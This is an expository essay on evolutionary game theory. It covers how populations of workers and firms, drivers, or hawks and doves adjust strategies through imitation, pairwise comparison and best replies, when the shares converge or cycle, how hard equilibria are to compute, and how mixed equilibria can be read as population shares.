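The state in which all workers shirk and all firms trust them is unstable, but a population can take a long time to leave it. Suppose that 1% of the firms start to inspect while all the workers keep shirking. Inspecting firms lose 2 and the average firm loses 9.92, so the number of inspecting firms grows at first by about 8% a month. On the city's timescale, it would take nearly five years for half the firms to be inspecting. An observer who watched for a year could easily mistake the starting state for an equilibrium.

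### Copying the lucky

Some natural ways of copying violate Weibull's condition on imitation. So far, the workers have compared average earnings. Suppose instead that they can see only what they and a colleague earned yesterday. Someone who worked earned 6, and someone who shirked earned either 10 or 0.

If people switch with probability proportional to the difference in earnings, this changes nothing on average. At 50% shirking and 20% inspecting, 2,500 of those who work pick a shirker, and 2,000 of them pick one who was not caught and earned 10. That is 4 more than they earned themselves, so 4% of them, or 80 people, start shirking. Of the 2,500 shirkers who pick someone who worked, 500 were caught and earned nothing. That is 6 less than the person they picked, so 6% of them, or 30 people, go back to work. The number of shirkers rises by 50, as before.

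Now suppose that workers simply copy anyone who earned more. If 45% of the firms inspect, shirking pays 5.5 on average, which is less than working. But 55 of every 100 workers who look at a shirker see someone who earned more and copy them, while only 45 of every 100 shirkers were caught and have a reason to copy someone who worked. Shirking therefore spreads although it is the worse strategy. If the firms copy one another too, the shares don't change when half the workers shirk and half the firms inspect. Both populations are then using all their strategies, but working pays 6 against 5 for shirking, and inspecting pays 3 against 0 for trusting. The first of Weibull's three cases doesn't apply, because the strategies that beat the average aren't growing. The populations stay permanently out of equilibrium because people respond to how often a strategy earns more and ignore how much more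 it earns.

Karl Schlag asked in 1997 which copying rules a person with very little memory and information should want. As Weibull reports, Schlag considered rules under which people switch only to the strategy of the person they observe. He looked for those that never lower their users' expected payoff, whatever the game, as long as the shares of opponents playing each strategy stay fixed. Among these rules, Schlag singles out one that improves payoffs at least as fast as any other. Under it, a person never copies someone who did worse, and copies someone who did better with a probability proportional to the difference in payoffs. This gives people some reason to imitate in the way that leads to the replicator equation, though it doesn't show that they do.

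Copying parts of a strategy causes a different problem. *Mentors and Recombinators* (2022) analyses a model in which learners combine parts of different people's strategies. In this model, strategies with higher payoffs need not grow faster, and a population in which everybody uses a strictly dominated strategy can be stable. Geneticists met a similar difficulty in the 1960s. In Selten's account at the seminar, sexual reproduction can lower a population's average fitness by separating genes that work well together. Weibull's results about imitation assume that people copy whole strategies.

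### Trying one alternative

Sandholm's pairwise comparison rules require about as little information as imitation does, but their stationary states are exactly the Nash equilibria. A person reviewing their strategy picks another at random from those available, regardless of how many people use it. They switch with some positive probability if its payoff is higher than that of their current strategy, and never otherwise.

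Both directions of the result are easy to prove. In an equilibrium, everyone already uses a strategy with the highest payoff in their population, so nobody who compares strategies switches, and the state is stationary. If the state is not an equilibrium, some people in at least one population use an inferior strategy. Some of them will pick the best strategy at a review and switch to it, and nobody leaves it, so its share grows. This also shows that the rules belong to Weibull's innovative class.

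When all workers shirk and all firms trust them, a firm that reviews its strategy will consider inspecting even though no other firm does, and will find that inspecting cuts its loss from 10 to 2. If every firm reviews monthly and switches with a probability of 1% per point gained, about 800 of the 10,000 firms start inspecting in the first month. Under imitation none would, because no firm is inspecting yet.

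Sandholm shows that if people usually copy others but sometimes pick a strategy from the list, the stationary states are again exactly the equilibria, however rarely people use the list. Both kinds of review move people toward strategies with higher payoffs on balance, in the sense that if we multiply the change in each strategy's share by its payoff and add up the results, the total is positive whenever any share is changing. The two movements therefore cannot cancel each other out. In the city, if one review in a hundred uses the list, about 8 firms start to inspect in the first month, and the others can then copy them.

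These rules require little information only if people can observe average payoffs. This is realistic for drivers, whom M. J. Smith modeled in 1984 using the simplest of the rules. The travel time on a road depends on everyone who uses it, so a driver who tries the road one morning learns roughly how long it takes. But a worker who shirks for one day learns only whether she was caught that day, not the average payoff from shirking.

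Suppose the shares are in equilibrium, with 20% of workers shirking and 40% of firms inspecting, and each worker who reviews tries the other strategy for one day. Of the 8,000 who normally work, 4,800 shirk without being caught, and 4% of them, or 192, become shirkers. Of the 2,000 shirkers, 800 were caught the last time they shirked, and 6% of them, or 48, decide to work. The number of shirkers rises by 144 in a month, so the equilibrium is not stationary under trial. If the workers copied one another on the same evidence, about 38 would switch in each direction and the shares would not change. The results differ because, under imitation, as many of those who work look at shirkers as shirkers look at those who work, whereas under trial four times as many people try shirking as try working.

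Imitation can work even when luck affects the results, but it never introduces a strategy that nobody is using. Players can find unused strategies by trial, provided each test is long enough to average out the luck. If they mostly imitate and only occasionally experiment, they keep most of the advantages of both methods, though the resting point shifts slightly.

### What each rule requires people to know

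| Rule | What a worker who reviews must know | Can an unused strategy spread? | Are the stationary states exactly the equilibria? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a colleague when dissatisfied | Her own payoff | No | No |
| Copy a colleague who does well | The colleague's payoff | No | No |
| Copy in proportion to the difference | Both of these payoffs | No | No |
| Pairwise comparison | The average payoffs of her own strategy and one other | Yes | Yes |
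| Brown, von Neumann and Nash's rule | The average payoff of one strategy and of the whole population | Yes | Yes |
| Best reply | The average payoff of every strategy, or the payoff table and all the current shares in the other populations | Yes | Yes |

The first three rules require only a single day's payoff. The fifth requires the population's average payoff, which Sandholm doubts people could easily find out unless somebody published it. They could also calculate it from the payoffs of all the strategies and the share of workers using each, but those figures are no easier to get.

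The best-reply rule needs the most exact information, because a tiny change in the share of firms that inspect can reverse a worker's best reply. If 39.9% of firms inspect, every worker who reviews her strategy should shirk, and if 40.1% do, every one should work. Under the other rules this difference hardly matters, because few workers switch to a strategy that is only slightly better. None of the rules requires a worker to know the firm's payoffs or its conjecture about her, whereas Aumann and Brandenburger's two-player theorem assumes she knows both.

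## When strategy shares settle and when they cycle

Under a rule that lets people take up unused strategies, such as pairwise comparison, a population that comes to rest is in equilibrium. Nash's third premise is that the frequencies are stable, so he assumes that the population does come to rest. Whether it does depends on the game and the rule. In some games almost any sensible rule leads to equilibrium, while in others every familiar rule leads to endless cycles. The city of workers and firms falls between these cases, because its shares cycle for ever if people copy one another but settle if they switch to best replies.

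### Games in which the shares settle

Sandholm describes four classes of game with general results about convergence. In a *potential game*, a single number calculated from the population state rises whenever somebody makes a profitable switch. Suppose 100 drivers choose between two roads. The first takes 10 minutes plus 0.2 for each driver on it, and the second takes 18 minutes plus 0.1 for each driver. Imagine the drivers joining the roads one at a time, and add up the travel time each finds on joining. A driver who moves to a quicker road lowers this total by exactly the time saved. The total can't fall for ever, so the drivers end up with 60 on the first road and 40 on the second, where both take 22 minutes. They reach this split whether they test alternatives, switch to best replies or (if both roads are in use) copy one another, as long as the shares move on balance toward the quicker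 road.

In a *contractive game*, when people leave one strategy for another, the payoff of the strategy they join rises no more than the payoff of the one they leave. Rock-paper-scissors is an example if a win is worth 2 and a loss −1. When a group moves from scissors to rock, the payoff of rock falls twice as much as that of scissors, so the move becomes less attractive as more people make it. Best replies, pairwise comparison and the replicator equation all lead the population in this game to equal shares, though the replicator equation does so only if every strategy is in use at the start.

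If a loss subtracts 2 and a win adds only 1, moving to rock makes rock more attractive relative to scissors, and the shares cycle under all of these rules. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, explain the instability by comparing average payoffs. At equal shares the average is −1/3, because so many encounters end in a win and a loss. When only two strategies are in use, as when the population moves from one best reply to the next, the average is never below −1/4.

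The third class is dominance-solvable games, where strategies can lose share in the order that elimination would remove them, without any player reasoning about the others. In Osborne and Rubinstein's game with the strategies Top, Middle and Bottom, no row player who switches to a best reply chooses Bottom, so Bottom's share shrinks. Once it is below half, column players who reconsider all choose Right. Once more than half of the column players use Right, row players who reconsider choose Middle, and the two populations approach the equilibrium.

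This works for best replies and for the replicator equation, but other reasonable rules can preserve strategies that no rational player would use. Sandholm takes the version of rock-paper-scissors in which a loss subtracts more than a win adds, and includes a twin of scissors that always earns slightly less than scissors. Under pairwise comparison, if the twin earns at most 0.31 less, its share keeps returning to at least a tenth of the population. People compare the twin with their current strategy, and it often beats rock or paper while the shares cycle, though it would disappear if they settled.

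In a *supermodular game*, the last of the four, higher choices by others make higher choices more attractive. For example, searching hard for partners pays a trader better if many other traders also search hard. If two towns play the same game and people choose best replies with some randomness in their payoffs, the town that starts with more effort always stays ahead. Because of this ordering, almost every starting point leads to a resting point instead of a cycle, and the resting point is close to an equilibrium if the randomness is small.

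### When workers and firms copy one another

Write *x* for the share of workers who shirk and *y* for the share of firms that inspect. Shirking pays 4 − 10*y* more than working, and inspecting pays 10*x* − 2 more than trusting. The replicator equation, the standard model of copying, then becomes

change in *x* = *x* × (1 − *x*) × (4 − 10*y*),

change in *y* = *y* × (1 − *y*) × (10*x* − 2).

As the shares move, the quantity

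2 ln *x* + 8 ln(1 − *x*) + 4 ln *y* + 6 ln(1 − *y*)

stays constant. Its rate of change is (2 − 10*x*)(4 − 10*y*) + (4 − 10*y*)(10*x* − 2), and the two terms cancel. The quantity is largest at the equilibrium and falls away in every direction, so the states that share any lower value form a closed loop around the equilibrium. The city travels round its loop for ever. If it starts with 50% shirking and 20% inspecting, it passes through these turning points:

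| Turning point | Shirking | Inspecting |
|---|---|---|
| Most shirking | 58% | 40% |
| Most inspecting | 20% | 76% |
| Least shirking | 2% | 40% |
| Least inspecting | 20% | 10% |

The average shares over a full circuit equal the equilibrium shares. The logarithm of *x*/(1 − *x*) changes at the rate 4 − 10*y*. It returns to its starting value after a circuit, so 4 − 10*y* averages zero and *y* averages 40%. The same argument with the logarithm of *y*/(1 − *y*) shows that *x* averages 20%. A similar calculation with ln(1 − *x*) shows that firms catch a shirker in 8% of all pairings on average, as in equilibrium.

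Much of Nash's prediction still holds over a full cycle. Workers average 6 a day whether they always work or always shirk, and firms also average 6 whether they always inspect or always trust. The long-run totals are the same as if the city had been in equilibrium all along.

But people choose at particular times, and the long-run average is a poor guide to payoffs at any of those times. Shirking pays about 9 when inspections are rarest and about 2.4 when they are most common. With the rates of copying assumed earlier, even a small cycle close to the equilibrium takes about 27 years, and this one takes longer. A worker may spend a large part of her career in a period when shirking pays more than working. She would be correct to conclude this from her experience of that period, even though the two strategies pay the same on average over the long run.

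Nothing brings the city back to equilibrium, either. A disturbance moves it to a different loop, where it stays until the next one. Hofbauer and Sigmund report that this weakness is general. When two separate populations follow the replicator equation, only strict equilibria, in which everybody's strategy is the only best reply, attract all nearby states. This rules out mixed equilibria, which are never strict. The average shares over time are also not guaranteed to match the equilibrium. When members of a population copy one another in the version of rock-paper-scissors with costly losses, even the averages keep moving.

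### Switching to best replies

Under best-reply adjustment, the shares in the city spiral into the equilibrium. From the same starting point, with both sides reconsidering at the same rate, shirking peaks at 62.5% and inspections then climb to 81%. Firms begin to trust again, and later workers begin to shirk again, but the next peak of shirking is only 26%. Each cycle is smaller than the last.

This is because the game is strategically equivalent to a zero-sum game. The worker's and firm's payoffs add up to 16, minus 16 if she shirks and minus 2 if the firm inspects. Each deduction depends on only one side's choice. We can therefore adjust the firm's payoff by an amount that depends only on the worker's choice, and hers by an amount that depends only on the firm's, so that the two always add up to zero. These adjustments don't change how much either side gains or loses by switching strategies.

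Hofbauer and Sigmund give a proof, which goes back to Brown, that strategy shares in zero-sum games converge to equilibrium. The proof adds what an average worker could gain by switching to the best strategy to what an average firm could gain by doing the same. This total is 1 + 2.4 = 3.4 at the start and 2.55 by the first peak of shirking. If 1% of people reconsider each month, the total falls by 1% a month, so it approaches zero, and at zero the shares are in equilibrium.

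The same convergence holds for fictitious play, Brown's equivalent procedure, in which two individuals meet repeatedly and each plays a best reply to the other's whole record. But we can't infer much from the convergence of the records about what the players do on any given day. Suppose that after 200 days the worker has shirked 125 times and the firm has inspected 81 times. She now works every day, and the firm inspects every day, until day 625, when the share of days she has shirked has fallen to 20%. The firm makes 425 inspections in a row without catching her. Anyone watching could predict and exploit this behavior, even though the records are approaching equilibrium.

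In 1964 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley showed that even the records need not settle. In a simple version of his example, two people play rock-paper-scissors, where a win earns 1 and a loss or tie earns nothing. The only equilibrium is for each player to choose each action a third of the time. In fictitious play, one player keeps winning until the other's best reply changes, then the other keeps winning until the first player's does, and the two continue to alternate. After the early rounds, each run is about 47% longer than the one before, so new play keeps shifting the record. Each action's share of a player's record swings between about 13% and 59% forever.

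The players do better in the cycle than they would in equilibrium, because they avoid ties. They earn a combined payoff of 1 in every round of the cycle, whereas in equilibrium they would tie a third of the time and average 2/3.

### Players who know only their own payoffs

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, trace such failures to a lack of information. They call a rule *uncoupled* if a player's adjustment may depend on everyone's current strategies and the player's own payoffs, but not on others' payoffs. Every rule described so far has this property. They prove that no smooth uncoupled rule leads to equilibrium in every game, or even in every game with a single equilibrium. The result does not assume that people move toward better strategies.

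In the example of the worker and the firm, the worker's equilibrium share of shirking is the cost of an inspection divided by the wage. If the cost is 2, she should stop at 20%, and if it is 2.1, at 21%. But an uncoupled rule doesn't depend on the firm's costs, and her own payoffs are the same in both cases. When 40% of firms inspect, the rule must therefore leave her where she is at 20%, at 21%, and at every other nearby share. By the same reasoning, when 20% of workers shirk, firms don't tend toward any particular rate of inspection.

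Neither side corrects its own errors, so a small patch of population states around the equilibrium keeps its area, to a first approximation, as the states move. The patch would have to shrink if nearby states converged to the equilibrium at a steady percentage rate. The theorem applies to rules that respond smoothly and would converge at such a rate. It does not apply to best replies in the inspection game, because workers' behaviour jumps when the inspection rate crosses 40%.

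The jump doesn't help in the three-player game that Hart and Mas-Colell use. Each player chooses heads or tails and wants to differ from the next player round the table. The only equilibrium is for all three to toss fair coins. Sandholm reports that best-reply adjustment ends in a six-sided closed path from almost every starting point.

Hart and Mas-Colell contrast uncoupled players with the players in the theorems about knowledge, who are in equilibrium if they are rational and know their own payoffs and what the others are doing. Uncoupled players have the same information, but it doesn't bring them to equilibrium if they start elsewhere. Uncoupled rules can reach correlated equilibria, in which players act on private advice from a common source. Hart and Mas-Colell conclude that coordination must enter through either the equilibrium concept or the adjustment process.

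### Rules that may use any information

Even players who know everyone's payoffs may not always reach an equilibrium. In *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) consider any continuous rule that determines the next step from the current state of play, whatever information it uses. They prove that there is a game with three strategies for each of two players in which no such rule converges to the equilibria in a strong sense.

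The equilibria of this game form a closed loop, which has a hole, while the set of all possible strategy profiles has none. A continuous process therefore can't carry every profile onto the loop, just as a rubber disc can't be shrunk onto its own rim without tearing. So from some starting points, the process never reaches equilibrium.

Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) point out in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* that the result depends on two special conditions. First, the game must be degenerate. Games whose equilibria form a continuum rely on exact coincidences among the payoffs, and almost every game has a finite number of equilibria. Second, convergence must be defined in a strong sense, which requires a single measure of remaining distance that falls until play reaches an equilibrium and has the same value all round the loop. If either condition is dropped,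 a simple rule always works, which is to choose one equilibrium and move straight toward it.

Milionis and colleagues also prove a version for approximate equilibria, in which nobody can gain more than a small amount by switching. It holds for a range of games around the original one, with a tolerance of up to about 0.09 when payoffs run from 0 to 1. This version doesn't depend on exact coincidences, but it still uses a demanding definition of convergence, under which the places where play can end up must be exactly the approximate equilibria.

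A rule that moves the worker and the firm straight to 20% and 40% can't explain how they learn the equilibrium, because they must find it before they start moving. It is also the kind of coordinated rule that Hart and Mas-Colell excluded, since the direction in which the worker adjusts depends on the firm's costs.

### How hard it is to find an equilibrium

Biggar and colleagues therefore look for the obstacle in computation. Computer scientists consider a problem tractable if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than some power of its size, and call the class of such problems P. Another class, PPAD, contains problems that always have a solution, and finding a Nash equilibrium is among the hardest of them. Nobody has found a fast method for finding equilibria, and such a method would give fast methods for every problem in PPAD.

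If players could quickly compute the direction of the straight walk in any game, a computer could calculate it from a single point and draw the line. Biggar and colleagues show how to search a line for equilibria quickly, so the computer would find the equilibrium, and P would equal PPAD. They also show that if a rule converges in every game, and both its steps and a measure of its progress are easy to compute, then PPAD would equal a smaller class, CLS. Most theorists doubt both equalities.

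They conjecture that no rule with easily computed steps converges in every game unless P equals PPAD. The difficulty of finding equilibria doesn't directly imply this, because a rule could have easy steps but need an astronomical number of them. They also show that a common style of proof, which treats the rule as a black box and uses only its next step at chosen points, is unlikely to settle the question.

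For Nash's populations, the number of steps to equilibrium matters as much as the difficulty of each step. If a city reliably came close to equilibrium within a few years whatever game it was playing, and a computer could simulate it efficiently, the simulation would be a fast way to find equilibria. So if PPAD problems are as hard as they seem, any city that can be simulated efficiently must fail to come close that quickly in some large games. This argument concerns only the worst cases, and implies nothing about a game with two strategies on each side, or about the drivers and their two roads.

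Players might accept an approximate equilibrium. If the tolerance shrinks as the game grows, finding one is as hard as any problem in PPAD. The evidence of hardness is weaker for a fixed tolerance. Aviad Rubinstein's *Settling the Complexity of Computing Approximate Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2016) shows that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for some fixed tolerance, but only by assuming a version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis for PPAD. In October 2026, algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the original hypothesis, which was that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes time exponential in the number of variables.

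The improvement is small. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle, 2026) gives an exponent proportional to *n* divided by the square root of log *n*, instead of *n*. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that a weaker hypothesis, which allows savings of this size, remains plausible and still supports many lower bounds. Rubinstein's assumption concerns a different problem and ignores logarithmic factors, so the new algorithms don't contradict it. But the hypothesis it was modelled on has turned out to be false, and the case that coarse approximate equilibria are hard to compute is now less secure. The results on exact equilibria and very fine approximations don't depend on Rubinstein's assumption.

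### Searching at random

The theorem of Milionis and colleagues does not cover rules that use chance or remember past play. Hart and Mas-Colell cite work by Foster and Young on uncoupled rules that keep play close to equilibrium most of the time, though it never stays there permanently. In one such rule, regret testing, a player keeps the same odds of playing each action for a long stretch and occasionally tries each one at random. If an action has done noticeably better than the player's average, the player draws new odds at random.

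Suppose the worker and the firm both do this and tolerate a shortfall of 1. Their odds then pass the test if the chance of shirking is within ten percentage points of 20% and the chance of inspecting is within ten points of 40%. Random draws land in that range one time in 25, and the players then keep those odds until a misleading run of luck makes one of them draw again. If they tolerate a shortfall of only 0.1, the range is a hundred times smaller, and the search takes correspondingly longer.

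A player needs very little knowledge to follow this rule, and need not even know that there is an opponent. The rule also differs greatly from Nash's picture, in which people accumulate evidence about which strategies do well, because a dissatisfied player discards that evidence and guesses. According to Hart and Mas-Colell, the only methods known in 2003 to work in general were variants of exhaustive search.

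Play settles more easily in games with an equilibrium in pure strategies. Hart and Mas-Colell's *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* shows that players who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can be certain of reaching one eventually. In the lost couple's case, each could return to the same floor if neither changed floors over the last two Saturdays and their own choice was a best reply, and otherwise pick a floor at random. At some point they will happen to meet on the same floor two weeks running, and after that they will always meet there.

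Players who remember only the last round can reach a pure equilibrium in most many-player games that have one, though not in all. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2026) studies games that have a pure equilibrium and in which nobody is indifferent between two of their own actions, given what the others do. In many of these games, a chain of best replies, with one player moving at a time, leads from any profile that is not a pure equilibrium to every pure equilibrium. If the number of actions per player is fixed, the proportion of games without this property shrinks exponentially as the number of players grows. Where the chains exist, players can switch to a best reply with some probability in each round and otherwise repeat their last action. Eventually they will happen to move in the right order to reach a pure equilibrium, and they will stay there.

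Potential games are vanishingly rare in the same collection, so convergence is much more common than that class suggests. But the count gives equal weight to every possible pattern of preferences, and the games people play may not be typical. The result also doesn't estimate how long convergence takes, and it doesn't cover the worker and the firm, whose game has no pure equilibrium.

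## Mixed equilibria as shares of a population

A single worker in the inspection game had no reason to shirk exactly 20% of the time. In Nash's populations, the equilibrium can consist of 2,000 workers who shirk every day and 8,000 who never do, facing 4,000 firms that always inspect and 6,000 that always trust. The 20% is then the share of workers who shirk, and no worker needs to choose it or know it.

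This way nobody has to randomize, but Alós-Ferrer (2000), in *Finite Population Dynamics and Mixed Equilibria*, points out that people are as indifferent as before, so nothing keeps the shares at their equilibrium values. If 500 of the shirkers went back to work, they would still earn 6. Only the firms would have a reason to respond, because with 15% of workers shirking, trusting pays 7 and inspecting 6.5. As firms inspected less, shirking would pay more than working.

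Osborne and Rubinstein (2001), in *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, say that the population reading could apply to animals or even flowers, but that anyone who uses it must specify the forces that rule out other steady states.

### Other ways to read the odds

The classical reading treats a mixed strategy as a deliberate decision to randomize. Osborne and Rubinstein agree that poker players bluff and governments audit taxpayers at random, but they doubt that mixed equilibrium captures the motive. A tax authority wants taxpayers to know its policy, and it is not indifferent between audit rates. The same would be true of the firm if it could announce an inspection rate that workers believed. At a rate of 41%, shirking would pay 5.9 and working would pay 6, so every worker would work, and the firm would average 9.18 instead of 6. The equilibrium describes a firm that cannot make such a commitment.

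Randomizing makes more sense for a player who fears discovery, since an opponent who learns her probabilities still does not know what she will do. *Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria* models players who differ in how likely they think it is that the opponent will find out their mixed strategy. In almost all two-person games, nearly every player then strictly prefers her strategy, even though play comes close to the original mixed equilibrium. The equilibrium probabilities reflect both deliberate concealment and the opponent's uncertainty.

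Harsanyi (1973), in *Games with randomly disturbed payoffs*, explains mixed equilibria without a random device by supposing that each person's payoffs vary slightly and that only that person knows the exact figures. Suppose that workers' cost of effort, instead of being exactly 4, is uniformly distributed between 3.5 and 4.5, and that firms' cost of inspection is uniformly distributed between 1.5 and 2.5. In equilibrium, the 19.3% of workers whose effort costs them more than about 4.31 shirk, and the 43.1% of firms that can inspect for less than about 1.93 do so. Except for those exactly at a threshold, everyone strictly prefers what they are doing. If the costs vary by only 0.05 in either direction, the shares are 19.9% and 40.3%. Harsanyi proved that in almost every game, any mixed equilibrium is the limit of such patterns as the private differences shrink.

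Osborne and Rubinstein criticize a looser version of this idea, in which people act on private information that doesn't affect their payoffs. If a manager's decisions depend on what he had for breakfast, a change in the price of eggs could upset the equilibrium. People also usually have better reasons for what they do. Harsanyi's workers do have such a reason, because effort is harder for some of them than for others.

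His reading also fits Nash's well, since it identifies which workers make up the 20%. *Learning Purified Mixed Equilibria* combines the two by placing slightly different people in a large population that learns. When each player has two strategies, the results match those of earlier models. When each has three, learning can sometimes lead to a mixed equilibrium, but the equilibrium's stability often depends on how the payoff differences are distributed. Small differences therefore give people a reason to stay in equilibrium but do not ensure that they reach it.

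In the last reading, which Aumann and Brandenburger use, the 20% is the firm's belief about a worker who has already made up her mind. Osborne and Rubinstein object that this predicts very little, and in the inspection game it rules out no action. The population reading makes a stronger prediction, because anyone who counts the shirkers and inspectors in the city can check it.

### Players who never meet themselves

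Population shares that match a mixed equilibrium may still leave people with a reason to switch strategies when members of a finite population play each other. Suppose that *n* people meet in random pairs, and that each member of a pair earns 1 if both choose the same of two strategies and nothing otherwise. An even split between the strategies corresponds to the mixed equilibrium. But nobody can meet herself, so each person meets her own type with probability (*n* − 2)/(2(*n* − 1)) and the other type with probability *n*/(2(*n* − 1)). With ten people, these are 4/9 and 5/9, so anyone would gain by switching. The gain shrinks as the population grows but never reaches zero. Bernergård and Wärneryd conclude that this equilibrium is an artifact of assuming infinitely many players.

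Their second example is a Battle of the Sexes, in which a pair earns nothing if both choose the same strategy. If they differ, the one who chose the first strategy gets 2 and the other gets 1. In the mixed equilibrium, two thirds of the players use the first strategy. With nine people, six use the first and three the second. Each of the six meets a user of the second strategy three times in eight and averages 0.75, but would average 0.625 after switching. Each of the three also averages 0.75, but would average 0.5 after switching. In this case, everyone strictly prefers to stay because the population is small.

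The difference lies in how each strategy does against itself. A player meets others who play her strategy slightly less often than its share of the population suggests, which hurts her if the strategy does relatively well against itself and helps her if it does badly. Bernergård and Wärneryd show that an equilibrium in which every strategy is in use survives this distortion exactly when each strategy earns no more against itself than any other strategy would earn against it.

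This difficulty does not arise in Nash's set-up. Bernergård and Wärneryd quote the passage in which he gives each position its own population, but all their examples have a single population. Suppose a village has five workers and five firms, with one worker shirking and two firms inspecting. A worker meets an inspecting firm two times in five whether she works or shirks, because she is matched only with firms. The equilibrium shares therefore leave her indifferent, as they would in a population of any size. The only problem is that some shares are impossible in a small population, since a village with four workers cannot have 20% of them shirking. But because separate populations preserve the indifference, the worker lacks the strict reason to keep her current action that players have in the Battle of the Sexes.

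### Hawk–Dove and evolutionary stability

Hawk–Dove is biologists' standard example of a mix within one population. Two animals contest a resource worth 4. A hawk fights for it, and a dove shares it with another dove but gives way to a hawk. When two hawks fight, each is equally likely to win the resource or to suffer an injury worth −10, so each gets −3 on average.

| | Hawk | Dove |
|---|---|---|
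| **Hawk** | −3, −3 | 4, 0 |
| **Dove** | 0, 4 | 2, 2 |

If a share *x* of the population are hawks, a hawk's average payoff is 4 − 7*x* and a dove's is 2 − 2*x*. Both equal 1.2 when *x* is 40%.

A formula makes Maynard Smith and Price's requirement about mutants exact. Write *u*(*s*, *t*) for the payoff to *s* against *t*. A strategy *s*, which may be mixed, is evolutionarily stable if for every other strategy *t*, and any sufficiently small share ε of mutants who use *t*,

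(1 − ε) × *u*(*s*, *s*) + ε × *u*(*s*, *t*) > (1 − ε) × *u*(*t*, *s*) + ε × *u*(*t*, *t*).

The left side is what the established strategy earns after the mutants arrive, and the right side is what the mutants earn. For small ε, *s* must therefore be a best reply to itself, and any other strategy *t* that does equally well against *s* must do worse than *s* against *t*.

In Hawk–Dove, every strategy earns 1.2 against the 40% mix. Against mutants who play Hawk with probability *q*, the mix earns 2.8 − 4*q*, while the mutants earn 2 − 5*q*² against each other. The mix earns 5 × (*q* − 0.4)² more, which is positive unless the mutants play the same mix, so the 40% mix is evolutionarily stable.

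The half-and-half mix in the coordination game is not evolutionarily stable. Mutants who always choose the first strategy earn 1 against each other, while the mix earns only 0.5 against them. Some games have no evolutionarily stable strategy. If all strategies always earn the same payoff, for example, mutants never do worse than anyone else. Maynard Smith therefore also proposed neutral stability, which requires only that mutants do no better.

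For games with two strategies, Bernergård and Wärneryd prove that a mix of both survives in a finite population exactly when it is neutrally stable. Both are true when the two strategies are best replies to each other, as Hawk and Dove are.

With three strategies, a neutrally stable mix need not be an equilibrium in a finite population. In rock-paper-scissors with payoffs of 2 for a win, 1 for a tie and 0 for a loss, equal shares are neutrally stable. But if thirty players are split equally, a rock player faces nine rocks, ten papers and ten scissors. She averages 1, and would average 30/29 if she switched to scissors, because she meets rock, which beats scissors, less often than the other two strategies.

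Bernergård and Wärneryd also give an example of the opposite failure, but it doesn't work as printed. One of its strategies is a best reply to itself, so players who use it would gain by switching. An example from Alós-Ferrer does work. Strategies A and B each get 2 against the other, 0 against themselves and 1 against strategy C. C gets 1 against A or B and 3 against itself. If 50 people use A and 50 use B, each averages slightly more than 1, and anyone who switches to C gets exactly 1, so nobody switches. If a tenth of a large population switched to C together, they would average 1.2 and the others 1. The group does better because its members sometimes meet one another, which a lone mutant can't do.

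Alós-Ferrer also studies how small groups adjust. With ten animals in Hawk–Dove, four hawks and six doves correspond to the equilibrium. A hawk averages about 1.67 and would get 1.33 by switching to dove, while a dove averages 1.11 and would get 0.89 by switching to hawk. If the animals switch to best replies, they reach this state from any starting point and stay there. If one animal at a time reviews its choice and copies whichever type earns more, the number of hawks keeps moving between four and six. If any number can copy at once, chance eventually makes them all hawks or all doves, and they stay that way because there is nobody different to copy.

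### One population or two

Suppose buyers and sellers form separate populations and play Hawk–Dove over a price. It is still an equilibrium for 40% of each population to play Hawk, but there are also two pure equilibria, in which one side always plays Hawk and the other always plays Dove. If the share of hawks drifts to 38% among buyers and 42% among sellers, buyers face more hawks than in equilibrium, so they earn 1.16 as doves and 1.06 as hawks. Sellers face fewer, and earn 1.34 as hawks and 1.24 as doves. Buyers therefore become more dovish and sellers more hawkish, and the gap widens.

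In a single population, an increase in hawks makes being a hawk less attractive to members of that population, so the share returns to 40%. With two populations, an increase in hawks in one makes being a hawk less attractive in the other, and the resulting fall in hawks there encourages a further increase in the first.

*Sampling Dynamics and Stable Mixing in Hawk–Dove Games* (Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber, 2021) reports a general version of this result. If the strategy with the higher payoff always becomes more common, two populations end up in one of the pure equilibria from almost any starting point, while one population always reaches the mixed equilibrium. The difference depends on whether players can base their choice on their role. Members of a single population can also reach a pure equilibrium if each can tell, for example, who arrived first. They can then play Hawk after arriving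 first and Dove after arriving second, a rule Maynard Smith called "bourgeois".

So the population reading does not justify every mixed equilibrium, and it is harder to defend in Nash's setting of separate populations. Arigapudi and colleagues doubt that buyers and sellers end up at the extremes, because in practice the two sides often share the gains fairly equally and bargaining often fails. They suggest that limited experience may be the cause. In one of their models, newcomers try each strategy a few times and keep the one that did better.

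Suppose that newcomers try each strategy twice, and that at first almost all sellers are hawks and almost all buyers are doves. If 1% of sellers are doves, about 2% of new buyers meet one while trying Hawk. They earn 4 − 3 = 1 from Hawk and 0 from Dove, so they become hawks. If 1% of buyers are hawks, about 2% of new sellers meet one while trying Hawk. They also earn 1 from Hawk, but 4 from Dove, so they become doves. The rare strategies are about twice as common among newcomers as in the population, so they spread. Both populations settle at about 42% hawks, close to the mixed equilibrium, which better-informed players would have moved away from.

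When newcomers instead sample opponents' past choices and play a best reply to them, the mix is harder to sustain. If every newcomer samples the same number of choices, two or more, the populations move to a pure equilibrium from almost every starting point. If some take small samples and others large ones, the mix can be stable.

### Small errors in the shares

In *State-Robust Nash Predictions in Population Games*, Sun and Guo (2026) call a prediction a state-robust equilibrium if each population's predicted mix remains a best reply when payoffs are calculated at any actual shares sufficiently close to the predicted ones. Almost no mixed equilibrium meets this condition.

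If the prediction for Hawk–Dove is 40% hawks and the true share is 41%, a dove earns 1.18 and a hawk 1.13, so the predicted mix does worse than always playing Dove. If the true share is 39%, it does worse than always playing Hawk. The predicted mix is therefore not state-robust, and since a single population has no other equilibrium in this game, no state-robust equilibrium exists.

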